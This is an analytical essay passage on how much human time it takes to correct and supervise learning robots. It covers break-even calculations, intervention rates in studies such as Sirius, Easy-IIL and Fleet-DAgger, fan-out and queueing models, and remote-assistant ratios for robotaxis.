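Suppose the cupboard task takes 60 seconds. The operator corrects the robot over 75 episodes, with retraining along the way, and intervention share falls from 30% to 10%. If the share averages 20%, the operator spends 12 seconds correcting in each episode, or 900 seconds in total. Each later episode needs 6 seconds of correction instead of the original 18, which saves 12 seconds. After 900 / 12 = 75 more episodes, the time saved equals the time spent correcting during the first 75.

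That calculation counts only active correction. An operator who has to watch throughout spends the full 60 seconds on every episode, before and after retraining. The 75 episodes then take 4,500 seconds of the operator's time, and retraining saves none of it unless the robot also becomes faster or the operator can look away.

| Operator time counted | Spent on 75 episodes | Saved per later episode | Break-even |
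|---|---|---|---|
| Active correction only | 900 s | 12 s | 75 episodes |
| Correction and monitoring | 4,500 s | 0 s | Never |
| The same, but episodes become 5 seconds shorter | 4,500 s | 5 s | 900 episodes |
| The same, but the operator can leave after retraining and return when called | 4,500 s | 50 s | 90 episodes |

The last row allows 6 seconds per episode for correction and 4 seconds for switching. Most of the time saved comes from no longer having to monitor the robot, so a modest improvement in the policy can save the operator a lot of time, but only if it makes the robot reliable enough to leave alone.

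Watching may be less tiring than steering. If a second of watching costs a fraction w of a second of steering, the break-even point in this example is

N = 75 × (1 + 4w) / (1 − w)

This gives 200 episodes when w is 0.25 and 450 when it is 0.5.

The calculation also assumes that the 75 episodes produced nothing except training data. If the robot was doing useful work that someone would have supervised anyway, the operator would have spent 18 seconds per episode correcting the original policy, or 1,350 seconds in total. Correcting and retraining took 900 seconds, so the operator has already saved 450 seconds. The only investment is then whatever resources the retraining itself uses.

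### Intervention share in Sirius

Liu and colleagues designed their system, Sirius, for this second situation, in which the robot works and learns at the same time. They tested it on two simulated tasks (fitting a square nut onto a column and hanging a wrench on a hook) and two real ones (inserting gears and packing a coffee pod). The policy was a recurrent network, much smaller than a vision-language-action model, that used two camera images. It started from 30 to 80 demonstrations, depending on the task, and went through three rounds of corrections and retraining.

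Intervention share fell over the rounds in all four tasks, and it fell further with Sirius than with intervention-weighted regression, Mandlekar and colleagues' method. The paper shows these shares only in graphs. On the nut task, interventions became rarer and shorter.

Neither method had more human data to learn from, because each round ended when the number of corrective steps reached a third of the number in the demonstrations. The operator could not have lowered their share of the work by letting the robot fail, because the human-robot team completed every task. Only one person corrected the robot on each task, so practice or greater tolerance may still explain part of the fall in that share. However, the policies also succeeded more often without help.

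When each round ends after a fixed amount of correction, the operator has to watch for longer as the policy improves. Collecting 1,000 corrective steps takes 5,000 steps of operation if the operator corrects 20% of them, and 50,000 if the operator corrects 2%. By the third round, the nut task had accumulated more than 3,000 runs, while the corrections from all three rounds amounted to about as many steps as the 50 demonstrations. If a run takes about 200 steps, that is 10,000 corrective steps out of 600,000. At the paper's approximate rate of 15 robot actions every two seconds, the operator would have corrected the robot for about 22 minutes and watched it for about 22 hours. This estimate is rough, but even if it were far off, monitoring would still be nearly all of the work.

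Liu and colleagues call their measure, the percentage of intervention, "a simplistic way of measuring human workload". In the journal version, they say the NASA-TLX questionnaire could be added and leave a study of mental workload to future research.

### Intervention rates in real-robot reinforcement learning

Recent projects often combine corrections with reinforcement learning. The projects below report intervention rates by task or method rather than by operator, so they are tests of learning methods more than user studies.

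In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy to adjust the movements of a vision-language-action model that stayed fixed. Their method estimates how consistent human corrections are in each part of a movement. If people always shift a charger the same distance sideways but vary in how high they hold it, the policy stays close to their sideways correction and has more freedom to find its own height. They compared this with RLT, an earlier method that also trains a small policy on top of a fixed model but doesn't estimate consistency. Both methods had the same amount of robot experience. In the table, intervention share is averaged over training, and all figures are percentages.

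| Task | Success, original model | Success, RLT | Success, BEE | Intervention share, RLT | Intervention share, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0 | 58.3 | 100.0 | 22.5 | 12.2 |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0 | 21.7 | 85.0 | 62.1 | 17.0 |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7 | 73.3 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 65.3 |
| Placing a bowl (simulation) | 28.3 | 76.7 | 90.0 | 26.2 | 27.4 |

On the charger task, training with RLT at first raised the robot's failure rate from 10% to about 42%. An operator who stopped training there would have had to make more rescues than before, and S would be negative. With about three times as much experience, RLT succeeded in 96.7% of runs, which saves only about seven rescues per 100 runs compared with the original model. The better the policy is at the start, the less further corrections can improve it. On the snack task, by contrast, the original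 model never succeeded, and BEE's policy succeeded in 85% of runs.

The shares don't show whether the operator's work declined, since an average of 17% could come from a share that fell from 40% to almost nothing or from one that stayed at 17% throughout. Such training can also involve a lot of human work. In the cloth task, the operator controlled about two thirds of the steps even with BEE, although training covered only the part of the task that needed precision.

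Another group reduced the operator's input by automating part of the job. In *UniIntervene* (2026), human intervention over three training runs was 57% lower than with HiL-SERL, a widely used method in which a person takes over during reinforcement learning, and average success across five real tasks was 8.6% higher. Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, reduced human intervention to 0.77%, with an average success rate of 89.67%. The reported reduction of at least 94.6% implies that human intervention was about 14% with the best competing method.

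The 0.77% figure counts only human intervention. The software could also hand control to automatic corrections or to a program written around the structure of the task, so the policy may have needed help more often. At this share, an hour of training contains about 28 seconds of human input. That saves the operator a lot of time if the software can also replace the watching and free them to do other work. Otherwise, they still spend a tedious hour watching the robot.

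If an operator has to be present during training, they spend at least as long as the training takes. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), which tested several methods on eight tasks, reports that online learning took at least 60 minutes to reach a workable solution. An operator who watches for that hour and then saves 12 seconds per episode would recover the time after 300 episodes. A factory may repeat a task that many times in a day, but a household robot might take most of a year.

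### Studies with recruited participants

The journal version of the Sirius paper adds a study of 12 students, only four of whom had teleoperated a robot before. After about ten minutes of practice, each gave 50 demonstrations of the nut task and then supervised 150 runs. There was only one round of corrections, so the study can't show whether a participant's later work declined, but it shows how much the effort and its benefit vary between people.

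Intervention share averaged 32% and ranged from 19% to 57% across people supervising the same task. This threefold difference is large enough to hide a real improvement from one round to the next if different people supervise the two rounds. Policies trained on one person's demonstrations succeeded in 14.0% to 42.9% of runs, depending on the person. With that person's corrections added, the range was 44.8% to 72.7%.

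In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, corrections made up about 40,000 of the 200,000 recorded steps, or 20%. This figure is an average across several tasks and stages of training.

#### Giving most of the corrections to an assistant

Developers can reduce the operator's initial work instead of increasing the amount of work saved later. In *Easy-IIL*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a program make most of the demonstrations and corrections. A person demonstrates the task once and marks which parts of the movement happen close to an object. The program, called the assistant expert, then uses existing vision models to find the object in a new position and shifts the demonstrated path to match.

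The assistant provides nine of the ten initial demonstrations, and the person steps in only if the assistant is about to fail. Four rounds of five runs follow. In each run, control switches at random between the assistant and the policy being trained, in blocks of eight movements. The assistant's chance of getting a block falls from 70% in the first round to 24% in the fourth. Near objects, where small errors matter most, the assistant always has control unless the person takes over.

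Ten people aged 20 to 27 used this system and three standard methods (HG-DAgger, intervention-weighted regression and Sirius) on two simulated tasks, in random order. Five of them also did two tasks with a real robot arm. The share of human actions was nine to ten times lower than with the standard methods, and the policies' average success rates differed by less than four percentage points. The table compares the system's mean raw NASA-TLX workload scores, out of 100, with those of the standard method that had the lowest total workload across the four tasks.

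| Task | Participants | Standard method | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball into a hoop (simulation) | 10 | 56.5 | 25.3 |
| Chicken into a saucepan, then the lid (simulation) | 10 | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| Cup onto a holder (real arm) | 5 | 62.5 | 28.8 |
| Toy duck into a cooker, then close it (real arm) | 5 | 81.7 | 38.3 |

Human input fell by about 90%, but rated workload fell by only 52% to 55%. Monitoring is a likely reason for the gap. Participants still had to watch every run and catch the assistant's mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues say they aimed to reduce active operation, not monitoring. The questionnaire isn't precise enough to calculate what share of the remaining workload came from monitoring.

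The ratings cover the whole procedure, including the initial demonstrations. Participants gave ten demonstrations with a standard method and one with the assistant, so part of the difference in ratings is not due to corrections. The paper reports p < 0.01 from a signed-rank test, but the smallest possible two-sided p-value with five participants is 0.0625, so the test must have pooled ratings across tasks or trials. The effect is large and in the same direction on all four tasks, but the statistical support for the real-arm results alone is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

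Separate tests with one participant give a rough idea of how much later work corrections save. After the ten initial demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 77.8% of basketball runs and 65.0% of saucepan runs. After 20 more runs with corrections, these rates rose to 90.0% and 86.1%, which means the corrections prevented about 12 failures per 100 basketball runs and 21 per 100 saucepan runs. If rescuing a failed run takes as long as watching a whole one, and the operator later attends only to failures, the time saved equals the time spent supervising the 20 runs after about 164 basketball runs or 95 saucepan runs. An operator who must still watch every run saves almost no time.

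The assistant could also do the job itself instead of the policy. After one demonstration, it succeeded in 91.7% of basketball runs and 88.9% of saucepan runs, slightly more than the policy trained on 30 runs. After 80 runs, the policy reached 97.8% and 94.4%. For a developer who already has such an assistant, training a policy therefore prevents about six failures per 100 runs.

#### Whether corrections carry over to another task

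Operators would recoup the effort of correcting a robot sooner if their corrections also helped with tasks it had not yet tried. Chen and colleagues tested this in their six-person study by letting the robot reuse rules from verbal corrections on the cup task when it had to stand a pasta box on a shelf. The robot needed no retraining, because the large language model that wrote its program took the saved rules as input when writing the next one.

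In one case, a participant told the robot to keep lowering the box until it touched the shelf and not to let go while the box was too high. The language model turned this into a rule for placing any object on a surface of uncertain height. The robot lowers the object by up to 25 centimetres, stops when it detects a force of about 5 newtons, and only then opens the gripper.

On the box task, participants gave an average of 4.67 corrections per trial when the robot started without saved rules and 0.83 when it started with the rules from their own session with the cup (p = 0.036). Three of the six gave no corrections when the robot started with saved rules. The difference is about four corrections per trial, so even four corrections on the cup task would be offset in about one trial of the box task. The reduction might not recur in every later trial, however, because a robot that starts without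 rules also acquires them as people correct it.

The trials with rules from the cup task came in the final round, so practice in wording corrections may account for part of the drop. Practice can't explain the result of a second comparison, in which nobody corrected the robot on the box task. The robot failed for all six participants without the saved rules and succeeded for four with them. But with so few people, a simple sign test on those four changes gives a p-value of 12.5%.

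The robot later succeeded with the box for all three participants who had given two or more corrections on the cup task, and for one of the three who had given a single correction. A split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur 20% of the time by chance. However, Chen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. If the robot happens to grasp the cup well, nobody corrects the grasp, so the robot has no rule to use when it later grasps something badly, which can leave the operator with more work in the next session.

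The two tasks were also designed to be similar. Both required a secure grasp, enough height to clear obstacles and a gentle release. The results therefore show that corrections can carry over between similar tasks, but a rule about lowering an object until it touches a surface would be of little use for folding a towel.

Automatic corrections may be a less effective way to build up such rules than human ones. In a separate test on eight tasks, an expert gave the robot up to five corrections per task, and its final programs succeeded in 81% of runs on average. When a vision-language model gave the corrections, the average was 38%. The model had trouble with faults that were hard to see in the camera images. One was the gripper releasing an object too far above a surface because the depth camera had misjudged the distance, a gap that a person watching the robot could see immediately.

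## One operator supervising several robots

An operator who corrects a robot for 20 seconds and then has a minute free could use that minute to help other robots. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can serve. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to get it working well again. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) introduced neglect time and fan-out as ways to compare robot interfaces. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) measured neglect and interaction times with people and used them to predict how well a team of robots would perform.

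### The fan-out formula

Suppose a robot works for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help. Each cycle lasts 80 seconds, and the robot occupies the operator for a quarter of it, so four such robots take up all of the operator's time. In general, a robot needs the operator for a share of time equal to interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time). Fan-out is the number of these shares that fit into the operator's whole time:

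fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can supervise, is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus 1. The ratio is the number of other robots the operator can help while the first one works alone, and the 1 counts the first robot. Making corrections shorter raises fan-out as much as making failures rarer by the same factor. For example, a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 20 seconds give a fan-out of 4. Either doubling neglect time to 120 seconds or halving interaction time to 10 seconds raises it to 7.

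If the robots differ, Crandall and colleagues check each one separately. A robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to help all the others. Suppose three robots each need 20 seconds of help. Two can work alone for 60 seconds, but the third can for only 30. The team is not feasible, because helping the first two takes 40 seconds, which is longer than the third can work alone.

Neglect time also depends on the lowest level of performance considered acceptable. A robot has a longer neglect time if it may slow to half its usual speed before anyone helps than if it must stay at 90%. A fan-out figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the performance standard used.

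### Measuring neglect time with people

To measure neglect time, Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes. After a participant finished helping a robot, the software kept them away from it for a set time of up to 60 seconds while they helped a second robot or did arithmetic. The researchers measured how fast the robot approached its goal, relative to its top speed, while the participant was away and after they returned.

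A robot driven by joystick needed almost constant attention. Robots that received one instruction at a time, such as "turn left at the next junction", had nearly stopped making progress after 30 seconds of neglect. Robots that followed a list of waypoints were still working at about 40% of capacity. When participants returned to a robot, its performance did not improve immediately, because they first had to work out what was happening. This delay is part of interaction time.

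In a later experiment, 13 people supplied measurements for predicting how long 24 others would each take to collect nine goals with a team of three simulated robots. The simpler robots took one instruction at a time, while the others planned their own route to an area that the participant chose. The predictions were mostly close to the actual times. But in complex worlds, teams with two or three of the simpler robots finished much sooner than predicted. Participants had spread the robots out, left them standing, and used whichever was nearest when a new goal appeared. The formula assumes that each robot has its own job, so it can't account for this strategy.

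These robots followed programmed navigation rules rather than learned policies. The experiment tests whether measurements from individual robots can predict a team's performance. It does not test how performance changes as the team grows, because every participant in the second group had three robots.

### Why waiting lowers the number

The fan-out formula assumes that robots never need help at the same time. Suppose all four robots in the first example stop together. The operator helps them one after another, so they wait 0, 20, 40 and 60 seconds, an average of 30. During that cycle, the four robots do only as much work as 2.9 robots that never wait:

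equivalent robots = number of robots × (neglect time + interaction time) / (neglect time + waiting time + interaction time)

If the times never varied, this queue would form only once, because the robots would return to work 20 seconds apart and need help again 20 seconds apart. Real failures are irregular, so queues keep forming. The table uses a standard queueing model in which neglect times average 60 seconds, interaction times average 20 seconds, and both vary randomly.

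| Robots | Mean wait per request | Operator busy | Equivalent robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 s | 47% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 12 s | 65% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 21 s | 79% | 3.2 |
| 5 | 32 s | 89% | 3.6 |
| 6 | 47 s | 95% | 3.8 |

With four robots, the number the formula allows, the team does the work of 3.2 robots. The sixth robot adds only about 0.2. A manager who looks only at output might still add it if robots are cheap, but the operator would have only about three free minutes an hour.

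Operators can shorten waits by sharing robots. If two operators serve eight robots together instead of four each, the mean wait falls from 21 seconds to 14, because a request waits only when both are busy.

### An estimate from the ThriftyDAgger user study

The ThriftyDAgger user study, in which the robots called the operator, provides enough data to estimate fan-out. With three robots, Hoque and colleagues recorded an average of 179.4 operator actions in 350 timesteps, so participants were controlling a robot 51% of the time. Each robot took up about 17% of the operator's time, which puts the ceiling on fan-out at 5.85 robots if no request ever waits.

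That is slightly too high, because it counts the time robots spent waiting for help as time working alone. Together, the three robots waited for about 77 timesteps and worked alone for 793.2, so fan-out is 793.2 / 179.4 + 1, or 5.4.

The queueing model fits this study well. Given the average neglect time of 100 timesteps and interaction time of 23, it predicts a mean wait of 9.6 timesteps per request, and the observed wait was 9.8. With five robots, the model predicts a wait of about 26 timesteps, and that the five together would do as much work as 4.1 robots that never wait.

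This projection assumes that people supervising five robots would work as quickly and as well as they did with three. They might instead forget what each robot was doing, rush their corrections or tire. The simulation waited for the participant's next action, so the projection also leaves out the time needed to switch between robots, which would count on a real production line.

A high fan-out can also mean that the operator is overlooking failures, because the measure doesn't distinguish a robot that is failing unnoticed from one that is working well alone. The same calculation gives 5.2 for HG-DAgger, in which participants had to notice problems themselves, but the robots completed just over half as many tasks as with ThriftyDAgger.

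### Which robot to help first

When several robots need help, the order in which the operator helps them matters. Suppose one needs a minute of help and two others need ten seconds each. The average wait for help is 43 seconds if the operator starts with the longest job, but 10 seconds if the operator starts with the short ones. The robot with the longest job may be about to drop something, though, so the best order also depends on what happens to a robot while it waits.

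Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, had software learn this decision from the operator. Participants first chose freely which of four simulated robots to control. The software learned to give each robot a score for how much the participant would want to control it, on the assumption that

probability of choosing a robot = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all robots

With three robots scoring 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Comparing the robots matters because an operator may ignore one that needs help when another seems to be in more trouble. In a test with a simulated operator and 12 robots, this method's choice matched the operator's 79% of the time, compared with 32% for a method that treated every ignored robot as not needing help.

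#### The study with twelve robots

Twelve people then supervised 12 robots crossing a video-game world with hazards and health packs. In one condition they chose which robot to control, and in the other the software switched them every 15 timesteps to the robot it predicted they would choose. Each participant used both methods, in counterbalanced order. The robots ran a very simple policy that copied the participant's recorded action from the most similar earlier situation.

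Teams performed significantly better when the software chose (p < 0.001). However, the test seems to have treated the 192 trials as largely independent even though they came from 12 people, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence. Retraining the policy on data from the assisted sessions did not improve it significantly more than retraining it on data from the other sessions.

Participants rated how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 to 7:

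| Statement | Participant chose | Software chose |
|---|---|---|
| It was easy to guide the robots | 2.92 | 4.50 |
| I was successful | 2.25 | 3.92 |
| I was successful (after seeing the score) | 2.92 | 3.25 |

The last difference was not significant, so part of the advantage participants felt disappeared once they knew how well they had done. Even with assistance, they rated ease only slightly above the neutral 4. These ratings suggest that choosing among 12 robots is itself a burden, but they do not fully measure workload.

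In a pilot version, the software only highlighted the robot it recommended. Participants found this confusing and preferred automatic switching. A recommendation gives operators another decision to make, since they still have to compare it with what they see. Automatic switching removes that decision but can interrupt a correction that needs more than 15 timesteps.

The software can't choose better than the person it imitates. If an operator has a habit of helping the wrong robot in a team of four, the software will extend that habit to a team of 12. The study also didn't compare different team sizes under the same conditions, so it doesn't show how many robots people can supervise before they start to lose track.

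### Return on human effort

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, proposed a measure for fleets with several operators. Return on human effort divides what the fleet achieves by the time people spend helping it. In their experiments, where each completed task counts as 1, the formula is

return on human effort = (people / robots) × completed tasks / (1 + human time)

Human time is measured in hundreds of timesteps, and adding 1 to it prevents division by zero. Suppose 10 people supervise 100 robots, which complete 2,000 tasks with 50,000 timesteps of help. The ratio of people to robots is 0.1, so the return is 0.1 × 2,000 / 501, or about 0.40. If the policy improves and the robots need only 20,000 timesteps of help to complete the same number of tasks, the return rises to about 1.0.

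A fleet can also score well on this measure while doing very little. If nobody helps and the robots complete only 100 tasks, the return is 0.1 × 100 / 1, or 10. Studies should therefore report this measure alongside the number of completed tasks. Human time here includes only the time spent helping, so it leaves out monitoring, as the formula for operator burden does, and also switching, which that formula includes.

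In the main tests, ten trained programs, rather than human operators, supervised 100 simulated robots that were learning to walk or to turn a cube in one hand. At each timestep, a rule ranked the robots by their need for help. The researchers' own rule put robots that had fallen or dropped the cube first, because only a supervisor could restart them, followed by robots in unfamiliar situations and then those at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, however, it left fallen robots idle so that the supervisors could spend their time on corrections that would improve the policy. This rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives.

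In a test with real robots, two people supervised four arms that pushed a block to a target. They sent one of four pushes over the internet or, if the block was out of reach, put it back by hand. The new rule again did better, but only slightly. Hoque and colleagues suggest that human choices made the policy's uncertainty a less useful signal. When two pushes are equally good, people sometimes choose one and sometimes the other, so the policy becomes unsure even though either would work.

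The test involved only two people and collected no workload ratings, so it evaluated the allocation rule rather than the operators. The researchers also assumed that supervisors always know what every robot is doing and can switch between robots without delay. Real operators lose track of robots and take time to switch, and both problems are likely to get worse as the fleet grows. *HECTOR* (2026), a system for coordinating robot fleets, still treats deciding when and how operators should check plans and intervene as a central bottleneck.

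### Vehicles per remote assistant

Robotaxi companies operate with far more robots per person than these studies do. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for every hour an assistant was on duty.

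The 43 is a staffing ratio, not a fan-out. Some vehicles are charging or parked at any moment, so fewer than 43 are on the road per assistant. But assistants need spare time to answer requests without delay, which means they could serve more vehicles if they were always busy. If all 3,000 vehicles were driving and the assistants were busy half the time, each vehicle would need 42 seconds of help an hour, and fan-out would be 86.

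Nobody outside the companies can replace these assumptions with real figures. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. In its letter to the senator, Waymo also treated its exact ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential.

The letters describe how companies handle queues. Waymo's assistants return to a shared pool after each request, which reduces waiting in the same way as the two operators sharing eight robots. The robotaxi company Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and says it can add staff, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available, which keeps waits for help short but reduces service.

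A staffing ratio can also reflect regulation. According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since relaxed the rule. This is a secondary source, but if it is right, the old ratio is weak evidence of how many vehicles one person could have handled.

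### Why advice takes less time than control

Waymo's assistants mostly give advice. When a vehicle's software is uncertain about a blocked lane, for example, the vehicle sends a query, and an assistant answers it or suggests a path. The vehicle keeps driving itself and can reject the response. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the vehicle resolves most queries before anyone replies. In a takeover, by contrast, the operator has to steer until the robot can continue alone.

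This difference has a large effect on fan-out. If a robot needs help every ten minutes and advice takes 5 seconds, fan-out is 121. If the operator has to take control for a minute instead, fan-out drops to 11.

Advice is also less urgent than remote steering. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that if nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Connection delays matter less too, because a car that steers itself can still brake for a pedestrian while it waits for advice. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A car travelling at 10 metres a second covers 2.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, which could be dangerous if someone were steering it remotely.

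Companies set different limits on remote driving. Tesla says in its letter that its assistants can drive a vehicle directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped vehicle off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 it had never used the tool outside training.

Advice can still cause harm if it is wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey describes an incident, reported by federal investigators, in which a Waymo vehicle relied on incorrect information from an assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles will reject unsafe advice. An assistant who answers in seconds also has little time to understand the scene, so assigning many vehicles to each person may lead to poorer answers.

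The robotaxi figures therefore can't be used to set staffing levels for robot arms that need hands-on corrections. If a can is tipping out of the gripper, the operator has to move the arm before the can falls, so the request can't wait in a queue. Advice suits failures in which the robot can stop safely and only needs to be told what to do next. Some requests from robot arms can take this form, as in Hagenow and Shah's system, where the operator pressed a button to choose between two possible paths. The number of robots one person could supervise would then depend largely on the share of failures that a button press can resolve.
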